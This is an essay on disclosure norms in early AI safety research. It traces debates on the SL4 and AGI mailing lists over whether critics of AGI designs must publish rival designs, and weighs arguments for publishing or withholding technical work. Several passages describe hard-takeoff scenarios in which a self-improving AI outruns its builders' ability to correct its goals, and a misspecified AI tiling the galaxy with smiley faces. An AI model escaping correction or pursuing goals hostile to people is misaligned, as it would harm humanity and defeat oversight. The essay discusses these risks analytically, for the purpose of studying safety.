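# Must Critics of AGI Designs Publish Their Own? Disclosure Norms in AI Safety Research

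## The people, the mailing lists and the dispute

Disclosure norms in AI safety research are the customs and written rules researchers use to decide which technical work to publish. Much of the early argument about them took place in the 2000s on a few public mailing lists, whose members wanted to know how to build a machine with general intelligence and whether it would be catastrophic. They often told one another that a particular design would fail. Some of these critics had published no design of their own, and their opponents complained about it. The complaint raises the questions of whether such a critic owes the public a rival design, an argument or neither, and whether people who fear a technology should publish work that helps others build it.

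### AGI, Friendly AI and hard takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across the same range of tasks as people. The name came into use through Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI researcher, who began collecting chapters for a book on ambitious AI projects around 2002. As he told Muehlhauser (2013) in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, his working title was "Real AI", but he asked friends for something less provocative and took the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in passing. In their preface to the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors distinguished this work from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence. At a workshop in 2006, Goertzel found that many AI researchers had AGI projects they didn't discuss openly because they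 feared for their reputations.

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI built so that its goals reliably benefit people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to every AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far the system later develops. He therefore ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, which he expected to fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain such a system by force. On those assumptions, safety has to come from the AI's goals, and a builder cannot leave it for later.

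A hard takeoff is a very fast rise of an AI from modest ability to far beyond human ability, through self-improvement. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an AI above some threshold would be able to make itself smarter and would then find still more improvements to make, as MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recounts. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this into a programme of work centred on a "seed AI". It would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained each time to make the next redesign, and continuing past the human level. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

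Someone who expects a hard takeoff has reason to think publishing an AGI design could be dangerous. If the design works, the first group to run it may have little time to correct a mistake in the system's goals before losing control. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, set out this reasoning to reject its premises that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture will probably have a hard takeoff, and that the result will probably be a superhuman system whose values do not lead it to keep people around. The worry is greater if intelligence is easier to engineer than Friendliness, since a public design then gives every reader the easier part. Someone who expects slow progress can publish a flawed design, watch it go wrong and repair it, as engineers do with most flawed designs.

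Before Yudkowsky had this worry, *The Plan to Singularity* called for the core architecture to be open source, like Linux. In a note added after July 2000, he dropped the idea in favour of a private research team, explaining that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought.

### The institute and the lists

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The non-profit moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2018, it made nondisclosure the default for its research. MIRI now describes its work as research and public outreach intended to help prevent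 human extinction from artificial superintelligence.

The mailing list SL4, whose first message dates from 6 February 2000, is a few months older than the institute. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the ideas about future technology that he thought most people were least able to discuss coherently. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant describes SL4 as an offshoot of Extropians, an older futurist list, and recalls AGI as SL4's biggest topic. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, with moderation and a preference for advanced subjects. One of the institute's founders had started the list, and much of the criticism of the institute appeared there.

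Goertzel opened a separate AGI list, which he dates to 2004. The readerships overlapped. In June 2006, Hibbard (2006) answered Yudkowsky on SL4 in *Re: Two draft papers* and copied the message to the AGI list and two transhumanist lists. Discussions also moved from smaller groups to larger ones. In *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, Corwin (2005) moved a discussion of AI design to SL4 so that more people could join.

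From 2006 the discussion moved to blogs, and many participants moved with it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November of that year, with Yudkowsky among its contributors. The two men argued there about fast takeoff in November and December 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material, and general posting opened in March. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads that Wei Dai, a cryptography programmer, started on Extropians from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009.

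Goertzel's side of the field turned to academic meetings instead. He and Bruce Klein organised the 2006 workshop in Bethesda, and an annual AGI conference began in 2008. He kept the conferences neutral between approaches, although he had firm opinions about which would succeed.

### Who had published a design by 2005

Yudkowsky had been the earliest to publish. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) was a 210-kilobyte design document that he estimated was half complete. New versions followed in 2000, and in 2002 he circulated a draft of a longer theoretical paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". By September 2005 his purpose had changed. In a message copied below *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005), he wrote that his concern was Friendly AI, not AI, and that he had renounced his earlier "blind exploration" and now meant to understand exactly what he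 was doing before he did it. By then he had published a good deal of theory but no practical design for a Friendly AI.

Goertzel led Novamente, an AGI project that he funded largely by selling narrower AI software. *Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted* (Goertzel, 2004) describes the state of the project's documentation in December 2004. An eight-page technical paper was public, but the full account was still a 29-chapter draft. It had been split into three books, and six chapters still needed revision. Some readers had seen early versions, and Goertzel's colleagues expected publication in 2005. In the blog post *A General Theory of the Development of Forms* (December 2005), he called the high-level design basically complete and said that he was still writing it up.

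Richard Loosemore criticised the institute's approach from the standpoint of complex systems theory, the study of systems whose overall behaviour is hard to derive from the rules their parts follow. He had published no design. In *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) said he believed other approaches to AGI would work, but refused to discuss them until his readers had understood his objection. By October he was proposing a method for finding a design, using a software environment in which someone with no great programming skill could compare a hundred designs in a week.

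Bill Hibbard worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, home of a Machine Intelligence Project that publicly called for collective, democratic control over the technology of mind. His book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) proposed using reinforcement to train an AI to promote human happiness. The proposal specified a learning method and a goal but fell far short of a full architecture. Yudkowsky complained in 2006 that Hibbard could answer any objection by appealing to some different, unspecified algorithm.

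On SL4, Michael Wilson, a programmer in Britain, often explained the institute's position while disagreeing with parts of it. He was looking for a practical design that fit the institute's theory of Friendliness, but had not published one. In *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) wrote that he wished Yudkowsky would publish more, and added that the same criticism applied to most people working on AGI, including himself.

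He was right about the field. By the end of 2005, none of the five had published a design complete enough for another team to build from, though Goertzel had come closest.

### Three demands

People on the lists asked one another for a design, an argument or a result, often more than one in the same message.

"Show your design" is a request for a description that others can examine and compare with their own designs. Goertzel (2002) drew up a questionnaire for this purpose in *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*. He planned to answer it for Novamente and to persuade other designers to do the same. The request can also serve as a reply to critics. Some readers of the Novamente draft thought its learning methods were too weak and that it needed a more innovative algorithm, but Goertzel remarked that they never suggested what it might be.

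"Show your argument" is a request for reasons definite enough to check, which a critic can give without having a design. Yudkowsky made this demand of Loosemore in September 2005. He relied on Bayesian decision theory, which treats reasoning as updating probabilities on evidence and choice as pursuing the best expected outcome. He asked Loosemore to name three subtleties of intelligence, or even one, that the theory could not describe given infinite computing power. Loosemore rejected those terms because he was objecting to the step from an idealised theory to the mechanism of a real machine, and infinite computing power would remove the difficulty he saw there.

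"Show your results" is a request for a working system. Loosemore made it in the same reply, through an imaginary complex systems theorist who wants to know exactly how a real computer would implement a full Bayesian AGI, and then to watch one form new concepts far from its original programming. He was therefore asking the other side for both a design and a demonstration while keeping his own approach back. In October he asked when Wilson had last built a complete AGI and tested its stability. Wilson (2005) answered in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* that nobody had ever built one, so this could not be a standard for research. That answer is sound for complete systems, but it does not excuse anyone from showing partial results, and Wilson had said a month earlier that he was working on a practical demonstration.

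The demands differ in how much a critic's answer would help someone build an AGI. A general argument about why a method fails may be of little use, while a good design would be of great use. If a hard takeoff is likely, a critic asked for a complete working system is being asked to run the experiment they want to prevent.

### Two kinds of failure claim

A claim that an AGI design will fail can mean that the system will not be intelligent, or that it will be intelligent and unsafe. Wilson separated the two in September 2005. He thought it entirely possible, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, to build an AI by relying on "emergence", meaning useful behaviour that the designer did not plan in detail. The institute claimed that doing so would be a very bad idea, because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. He said the further claim, that a strictly rational design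 was also the better route to AGI apart from safety, was weaker and stood in public only as opinion.

Loosemore's main claim was that a Bayesian system would run smoothly for a while on knowledge its programmers had arranged for it, then gradually seize up. He also concluded that if working AGIs are complex systems, an absolute guarantee of Friendliness is impossible, though other indications of Friendliness might still be available.

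A working AGI would refute the claim that its design cannot produce intelligence. The claim that a design is unsafe is harder to test, because the decisive test might cause the harm, so the two sides have to rely on theory and on evidence from weaker systems. They could also disagree about which claim a critic was making. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI trained on smiling human faces might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* Hibbard objected that this AI was intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He thought the warning depended on an unstated prediction that the AI would be incompetent.

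### What survives of the lists

A large public archive of SL4 survives on Wei Dai's site. Its message count had reached 15,812 by 26 August 2006, when Loosemore (2006) reposted his main arguments in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. Messages from the AGI list survive on a public mail-archiving service. Dai also keeps an index of the older Extropians list, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* is a more readable edition built from a surviving bulk copy of that list's data. Smaller lists are harder to trace, though some of their messages survive as quotations, such as those Corwin copied to SL4.

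These archives are good evidence of what people said in public and when, but they leave out private mail, unpublished drafts and code, and anything that moderation kept off a list. The early readers of the Novamente book, for instance, appear on SL4 only in Goertzel's summary of their complaints, beside his replies. Wilson reported seeing the institute make steady progress on the precursors of a formal theory, but readers without his access had no way to check his claim.

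The absence of work from an archive is therefore weak evidence that it was never done. Loosemore overlooked this in October 2005, when he told Wilson that Wilson had never come near trying a certain kind of experiment. Wilson asked how he could know that, and said he had written exploratory programs on a fairly diverse range of architectures, including a problem solver that used enhanced genetic algorithms. He had not published them. A reader can tell from the archive that a critic had no public design at a given date, but not whether he had a private one.

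## Does a claim that a design will fail require a rival design?

Whether Wilson or Loosemore had an unpublished design would matter to their criticisms only if the truth of a failure claim depended on what the critic had built. The simplest argument against this is that a flaw in a design is a fact about that design. If an AGI design has no means of forming new concepts, that is true whether or not the critic has a design, and anyone with the description can check it.

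### Flaws that stand by themselves

An impossibility proof is the most decisive way to show a flaw. Suppose a design relies on a module that can decide whether any given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so nobody can build the module. A critic can also give a counterexample, a case in which the system would do the wrong thing even though every part worked as described. Yudkowsky offered his smiley-face AI as one. Or the critic can show that the design lacks a component for a task the system must perform.

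These criticisms can go wrong, but for reasons that don't depend on whether the critic has published a design. Turing's proof doesn't rule out a module that gives the right answer for most of the programs it will be given. Hibbard objected to what the smiley-face example assumed about the AI's competence. A designer can often supply a missing component, in which case the critic has shown only that the design as written would fail.

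Yudkowsky made a similar point about designers in December 2004, when he answered an essay by Justin Corwin on the economic impact of AI. Corwin had doubted that non-profits such as the Singularity Institute were better suited to the work, since he didn't think a few people with no money could solve AI. Yudkowsky told him not to defend his plan by saying that someone else's was worse. He argued that a plan has to work whatever anyone else is doing, and that "being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". By that standard, a designer can't defend an inadequate design by pointing out that the critic has nothing better.

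### Cryptanalysis and perpetual motion

Cryptographers don't require someone who breaks a cipher or related system to offer a replacement. In 2004, a team led by Xiaoyun Wang published collisions for MD5, a widely used function that condenses a file into a short fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint, and a secure function should make one practically impossible to find. Anyone could run MD5 on a published pair and see that the fingerprints matched, whether or not Wang's team had a better function.

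A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine before looking at the drawings, because a machine that does work forever without a supply of energy would violate the conservation of energy. The physicist has no obligation to design a better one.

Neither comparison fits AGI well. MD5 had a complete public specification and an agreed standard of failure, while the AGI designs of the 2000s had neither. Novamente's full description was still in draft, and researchers disagreed about what general intelligence was. A designer could therefore answer an objection by changing the design, or by arguing that a general intelligence could do without the missing ability. A prediction that an AGI project will stall may also take a decade to test, whereas checking an MD5 collision takes a moment.

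The comparison with perpetual motion also depends on a theory that both sides accept. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher of science Lakatos (1968) showed why this matters with an imaginary test, in which astronomers at the Jodrell Bank radio observatory find that the positions of orbiting radio stars conflict with the best theory of gravity. The astronomers worked out those positions from radio signals using a theory of radio-optics, so they can blame either theory. Lakatos called the theory they decide to trust the "touchstone". He argued that the experiment itself shows only that the theories are inconsistent with one another.

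An inventor can't seriously reject conservation of energy as a test of a design. Researchers had no comparable test for intelligence in 2005. Yudkowsky judged designs by Bayesian decision theory, and Loosemore judged them by complex systems theory. Loosemore rejected the other side's test when he compared the Bayesians to Ptolemaic astronomers, who could fit any planetary motion by adding epicycles. A refutation from either theory could persuade only people who already accepted that theory. A critic of an AGI design therefore has to defend a theory of intelligence as well as apply it. Publishing a rival design on paper would not change this, since the critic would judge the rival by the same disputed theory.

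### Why scientists may wait for a better theory

The most serious support for demanding a rival design comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) held that scientists never abandon a paradigm, the framework of theory and method that a field shares, merely because it conflicts with observation. They compare it with both nature and a possible replacement, and they reject it only when they accept the replacement. Kuhn thought that a person who rejects a paradigm without replacing it has given up science and will be seen by colleagues as "the carpenter who blames his tools".

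Scientists are sometimes right to keep a theory despite a failed prediction. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth. Some people proposed changing the inverse square law. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the law could account for the motion and that mathematicians had applied it wrongly. A critic who rejected Newton's theory in 1740 because of the discrepancy would have been wrong, even though the discrepancy was real.

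Lakatos thought that scientists should reject a theory, removing it from science, only when they have a better one that explains more and whose extra predictions have partly come true. A refutation without such a rival still shows that something needs revision. He argued that every theory faces counterexamples from the start, so scientists who rejected theories on counterexamples alone would have to reject all of science.

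Refutations can also be mistaken. In the nineteenth century, Prout hypothesized that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Stas measured chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5, but this counted against Prout only if purified chlorine was a single substance. Chemists later learned that it is a mixture of isotopes, and Lakatos considered the case a victory for Prout.

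If critics must offer a rival design, an AGI team should keep working on a design with known flaws until somebody offers a better one. *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis* (Kline, 1988) quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who gave a practical reason for wanting an alternative. An awkward result may come from a faulty calculation or observation, but if an alternative succeeds where the old theory did and also explains the awkward result, that shows the fault lay in the theory.

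Kline thought that Kuhn's conclusion did not follow. Nobody can refute a theory conclusively, because a background assumption might always be at fault instead. But scientists can reject a theory on weaker grounds, for instance when the background assumptions are extremely probable, even before they have another theory.

One of Kline's examples supports the other side. In the 1830s, John Herschel and David Brewster thought that the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum appeared because gases in the Sun's atmosphere absorbed some of the light. James Forbes reasoned that light from the Sun's edge passes through more of that atmosphere and should show more and broader lines. He found no difference during an eclipse in 1836. Brewster repeated the work and agreed that the hypothesis had failed, although, as Kline says, nobody had a rival to it. However, Kirchhoff's 1859 explanation was also absorption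 in the Sun's atmosphere, so Forbes had drawn the wrong conclusion from a reasonable test.

Maxwell's doubts about the kinetic theory of gases are a better example for Kline. The theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, gave the wrong ratios for the specific heats of some gases. Maxwell tried giving the molecules increasingly complex internal structures, then tried to prove that no internal mechanism would produce the right numbers. He concluded that the theory was beyond repair, though he had no idea what would replace it. Decades later, quantum mechanics showed that the fault lay in the classical physics he had applied to the molecules. He was wrong to give up on the whole theory, but right that no classical mechanism would save it.

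Maxwell offered an argument about repairs instead of a rival. A critic of an AGI design needs the same kind of argument, because designers usually answer an objection by promising that a later version will deal with it. Showing that all the obvious fixes fail supports a much stronger conclusion than finding a defect in the current version.

Kuhn's claim also applies only once a field has found its first paradigm, and the people on SL4 did not share one. Lakatos may also have allowed exceptions to his rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points to his treatment of Marxism, which he seems to have thought people could reasonably give up even if no rival theory could predict the fate of capitalism. He objected that Marxists explained away each failed prediction. Lakatos called a research programme "degenerating" when its successive versions predict nothing new, or predict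 new things that turn out to be false. A critic could use an AGI project's own record to argue that it is degenerating.

The main difference between these cases and AGI is that a flawed theory can still be worth using. Astronomers need some theory of gravity to calculate with, and a flawed one is better than none. Nobody needs to run a flawed AGI in the same way, just as nobody should build an unsound bridge because it's the only design available. This reply assumes that people can choose not to build AGI, which Yudkowsky doubted. He told Corwin that human survival required somebody to build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together" a self-improving one. If he was right, stopping one project only changes who finishes first, and someone must eventually produce a better design. That is a good reason to work on one, but it doesn't make a claim that an existing design will fail any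 less likely to be true.

### When nobody can find an alternative

A long and fruitless search for alternatives might count in a design's favour. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked when scientists may reason this way about theories. As Hartmann (2016) presented the argument in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, scientists have one reason to believe a theory if it satisfies several desirable conditions and they have tried hard to find an alternative but failed. Their failure suggests that there are probably few alternatives, which makes the theory more likely to be right. A critic who produces a rival design would take that support away.

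Philosophers dispute the argument even for physics. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, objected that it begs the question, because it can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without new observations. The argument was weaker still for AGI in the 2000s, because few people had searched for designs and those who had were pursuing many different approaches. Two AGI designs can also both work, as two different aeroplanes can both fly, whereas two conflicting theories of gravity can't both be true. Finding a second design is therefore little evidence against the first.

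### What a rival shows about the critic

The demand for a rival design makes more sense as a test of the critic. Every attempt to build an AGI had fallen short by 2005, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted failure every time and been right. That person would struggle to write a plausible design. Readers who can't follow a technical objection therefore have some reason to give more weight to a critic who has tried to solve the problem. The attempt may also have taught the critic how hard it is to do better, which is part of what Goertzel found missing in Novamente's early critics.

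However, a design on paper was poor evidence of competence when nobody had a working AGI to compare it with. Demanding a rival design would also favour overconfident people, because someone who underestimates the problem can write a design quickly, while someone who sees the difficulties may have little to show. A record of specific criticism would be better evidence. If designers have accepted several of a critic's earlier objections, or the critic has correctly predicted where particular programs would get stuck, readers have good reason to trust the critic's judgement, and nobody has had to publish a step towards AGI.

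A rival design can also help protect readers from objections that prove too much. If a critic with their own design argues that no system made of simple parts following fixed rules can understand anything, they have to explain why the objection doesn't apply to their design. But readers can use a simpler test, which is to check whether the objection would also rule out the human brain. The brain is a general intelligence made of cells that obey the laws of physics, so any objection that rules it out must be wrong. By the same test, Turing's proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop doesn't rule out general intelligence, because people can't decide this either.

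The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but it is less helpful for judging claims about safety, because nobody has an example of a safe mind far more capable than a human one. The objection that every known AGI design is unsafe might be correct, just as the objection to perpetual motion is correct about every such machine. A critic who holds this view can't supply an acceptable rival design, so requiring one assumes that the view is false.

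### What each claim commits a critic to

How much critics must defend depends on what they have claimed. In the running example of *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011), Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma can ask whether he is sure without having to show that there is phosphorus in the tube. But if she says that he is wrong and there is life in the tube, she has made her own claim and must defend it if he asks. She can also give what van Laar and Krabbe call a weak denial, such as "I don't think so", which means only that she doesn't expect him to convince her.

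On an AGI list, the designer who says that a system will become intelligent has the first burden of proof. A reader who answers "I'm not convinced" doesn't have to give a counterargument, although van Laar and Krabbe think the discussion will go better if the reader explains the doubt. A reader who answers "it will fail" does have to give an argument, but it doesn't have to include a rival design, because the claim that this design won't work is compatible with every other design failing too.

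A critic owes more when attacking something that the whole discussion takes for granted. For example, biologists presume that life needs phosphorus. Van Laar and Krabbe say that if Wilma questions this, Bruce may ask her both to explain her doubt and to justify raising it, since he may have entered the discussion on the understanding that they agreed. Most people on SL4 assumed that humans could build a general intelligence, so an objection that implied otherwise needed more explanation than a complaint about one learning rule.

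Critics often claim more than that a design will fail. A critic who says "Only my approach can work" is claiming both that no other approach can work and that their own can. The first claim needs an argument that covers designs nobody has written yet, and the second needs a description detailed enough for other people to look for flaws in it. Wilson was careful to present the institute's preference for rational design, safety aside, as opinion.

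Showing a flaw in the current approach also doesn't establish that a better one exists. The brain shows that some approach works, but no AGI designer doubts that. Critics who claim to know of a better approach have to give some idea of what it is. In *On Designing AI*, Yudkowsky made fun of people who decide that selling apples is the wrong approach and then propose to sell "nonapples". A reader of the essay *Selling Nonapples* replied that a negative name can refer to something definite. "Asynchronous" programming literally means any programming that isn't synchronous, but programmers use the word for a fairly specific method. Whatever the alternative is called, the critic has to describe it well enough to narrow down what to build. Loosemore refused to discuss the other approaches he believed in. His refusal didn't weaken his objection to the Bayesians, but it gave readers no reason to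 share his confidence in the alternatives.

A critic who recommends funding something else is making a comparison, and must give a reason to think the money would do more good there. Proof that one project will fail isn't enough. The alternative needn't be an AGI design. It could be theoretical work, or saving the money until somebody has a better idea. Critics should take particular care when estimating how much money or how many people a project needs. Yudkowsky warned Corwin that people who find a problem baffling don't know enough to say how many people it would take to solve it. The warning applies equally to a critic who calls a project too small to succeed.

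### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks a design has a 30% chance of working, and a critic says it will fail. The reader believes there is a 90% chance the critic would say this if the design would fail, and a 60% chance if it would work. Out of 1,000 such designs, 300 would work, and the critic would condemn 180 of them. The other 700 would fail, and the critic would condemn 630 of those. So 180 of the 810 condemned designs would work, and the reader's estimate falls to about 22%.

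Now suppose the critic identifies a specific flaw, and competent people inspect it and can't find a way around it. The reader expects to see such a flaw in half of the designs that would fail, but in only 2% of those that would work. Out of 1,000 designs, 350 that would fail and 6 that would work have such a flaw. The chance that the critic's target works is therefore 6 in 356, or about 2%.

The two estimates differ because of the ratio between the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior odds of failure by that ratio:

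odds of failure after the evidence = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (probability of the evidence if the design would fail ÷ probability of the evidence if it would work)

The ratio is 1.5 for the critic's word and 25 for the flaw. An objection that the critic would raise equally often against good and bad designs has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the estimate at 30%, however convincing it sounds. Objections that would also rule out the brain are like this.

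If the critic publishes a rival design on paper, the reader learns nothing directly about the original design but may learn something about the critic. An impressive rival might persuade the reader that the critic is more discerning and would condemn only 20% of the designs that work, which lowers the estimated chance that the original works from 22% to about 9%. A muddled rival might suggest that the critic condemns good and bad designs equally often, which would return the estimate to 30%.

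| What the reader knows | Probability if the design would fail | Probability if it would work | Chance that the design works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic says it will fail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 22% |
| The same, after an impressive rival | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9% |
| The same, after a muddled rival | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
| A specific flaw survives inspection | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2% |

Once inspectors have confirmed a flaw in a design, a rival design adds very little evidence that the original will fail. The reader no longer has to rely much on the critic, because the inspectors examined the flaw too. If the flaw is the critic's reason for predicting failure, that prediction shouldn't further lower the reader's estimate of the design's chance of success. The documentation for a rival might include another argument about the original, such as that any general intelligence needs a component the original lacks. That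 argument would change the estimate, but the critic could have published it without the rival design.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends most on the 0.02, which assumes that inspectors rarely overlook a way around a flaw. That assumption is reasonable for MD5 but optimistic for AGI in 2005. If inspectors would wrongly confirm a fatal flaw in 20% of working designs, the final estimate rises from 2% to about 15%. Without an accepted theory of intelligence, an argument about an AGI design may be only slightly stronger evidence than a good critic's word.

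### A reason too dangerous to state

Some critics may say that they have found a flaw but that describing it would be dangerous. They can be right, because if a design fails because it lacks one component, naming that component lets everybody know what to add. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

But if nobody can inspect the flaw, readers have only the critic's word for it. In the worked example, they would put the design's chance of success at 22% rather than 2%. They can go lower if the critic has a good record. They should be more wary of the claim if the critic often appeals to secret reasons, since someone with no reason can make the same appeal.

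Critics who merely doubt a design may keep their reasons to themselves, although van Laar (2014), in *Criticism in Need of Clarification*, argues that making clear why they doubt it helps the discussion. Critics who assert that the design will fail have to defend the assertion, and they can't do that with a reason they won't give. The work on burden of proof suggests that they could instead make a weak denial, saying only that they don't expect the designer to convince them.

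How much harm a critic's silence could do depends on how the design would fail. If the flaw would prevent the system from becoming intelligent, the designer wastes time and money, and a critic who fears AGI may be content with that. If the flaw would make an intelligent system dangerous, a designer who hasn't been warned may run it. The critic then has a strong reason to tell the designer privately, even if publication would be a mistake.

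Critics can also give readers evidence without publishing the flaw. They can show it to an inspector trusted by both sides, who reports only whether it is real. A competent inspector could bring the estimate most of the way down to 2%. Critics can also predict which task a prototype will fail, without explaining why. Similarly, cryptanalysts can prove they have broken a cipher by decrypting a message someone else chose, without revealing their method.

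A sealed document offers weaker support. Kuhn mentions that Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy early in the crisis over phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed burning materials released. A critic of an AGI design could do the same and later prove that they had a specific reason by a certain date, but readers can't judge the reason until somebody opens the note.

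## Arguments and models for publishing or withholding technical work

A critic who seals a reason in an envelope has decided that publishing it would do more harm than good. Anyone with a design, proof or partial theory that might help build AGI faces the same decision, even if they have never criticised anyone else's work.

### What a publication can give away

Much of the vocabulary for withholding research comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm, partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared developer can work out alone. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create an idea hazard. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which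 of many public ideas is the powerful one.

By this classification, a sound AGI design with working code would be a data hazard. Criticism usually reveals less than a design, but it can still reveal something. A critic who says that a design will fail because it lacks one component creates an idea hazard, and one who warns that a particular line of research is the most dangerous creates an attention hazard, even if every paper in it is already public.

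Withholding work also carries risks. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He also described cases where secrecy comes too late to help. Discoveries tend to leak, so a country with a comfortable military lead can make itself less safe by inventing the next generation of weapons, which its enemies will eventually copy. By the same reasoning, a group that fears AGI should avoid some discoveries altogether.

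Bostrom lists possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are, or weighing them against the benefits of knowledge. Showing that a result falls under one of his headings therefore doesn't prove that its author should withhold it.

### Separating safety from capability

Some results advance both safety and capability, which complicates the obvious compromise of publishing safety work and withholding capability work. Suppose a researcher works out how an AI can rewrite its own code without changing its goals. Someone building a Friendly AI needs this to keep it Friendly, but someone who cares only about the system's power may need most of it too, because a system that damages itself with each rewrite won't improve for long. The overlap was large in Yudkowsky's approach because he wanted safety to come from the AI's goals. MIRI later gave this overlap as a reason for its 2018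 policy.

Other safety work is easier to separate from capability work. A demonstration that an existing system misbehaves, or an argument that a certain goal would be disastrous, may do little to help a builder make a system more intelligent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses this difference to propose four levels of disclosure, which let a laboratory publish the evidence for a safety claim without the details of a capability. The proposal follows the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and records of side effects but not their methods of synthesis.

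That arrangement suits a field with systems to test. In 2005 nobody had an AGI to test, so the evidence that a design was safe was mostly the theory behind it. If a researcher withheld the theory, readers had almost nothing to check.

### What outsiders contribute

Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI*, written in 2007 or later, made the fullest early case for publishing. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would remain friendly as it changed itself. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where nobody can prove what it will achieve. Without a proof, he thought, the next best protection was to have as many intelligent people as possible search the design for flaws. He added that even a proof could contain errors, and that open publication was the best way to find them.

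A commenter in the 2011 LessWrong thread *Self-improving AGI* described a danger of several teams working in secret. One team may discover that a promising approach leads to an AI that only seems friendly, and if it says nothing, the others may take the same approach. This argument applies to the critics on SL4, since a published claim that a design would fail might be the only warning another team gets.

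Outsiders who can make a design safer can also make it more powerful, so their help is not automatically an argument for openness. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives a reason to expect that safety would gain more than capability. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about whether their system works, but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety can last longer, and outsiders may correct it. Outsiders may also care more about safety than the developers do, because everyone shares its benefits. However, openness could dilute the focus on safety in a group that is already unusually altruistic.

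This supports review by outsiders, but not necessarily by everyone. A few independent reviewers bound to secrecy would share less of the team's wishful thinking, though they would miss errors a larger group might find. For trained models, reviewers may also need access to the system itself. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, mentions that a model's logits, the raw scores behind its choice of each word, are useful for evaluating safety.

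Finding a flaw also helps only if somebody can fix it in time. People could stop using MD5 after Wang's team broke it, but if a hard takeoff is possible, someone may already be running a public AGI design when another reader finds its fatal flaw. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field, and warned against applying the norms for software vulnerabilities wholesale to AI.

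Recruitment is a more practical reason to publish. Researchers like to build reputations, and Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most able young researchers, who gain most from showing their ability. A small non-profit especially needs to publish because it can't easily compete on salary. But the benefit goes first to the organisation, and Bostrom left it out of his assessment of whether openness is good for the world. If the recruits then work on a dangerous design, the organisation's success may leave the world worse off.

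### Hibbard's case for public accountability

Hibbard's political argument starts from the view that the designers and funders of superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, much as elected officials act for voters, because everyone will live with the results. People who act for others are tempted to serve themselves, and the usual remedy is to make their decisions visible. Hibbard held that for AI this includes making the design visible. His argument applies even if outsiders find no errors in the design.

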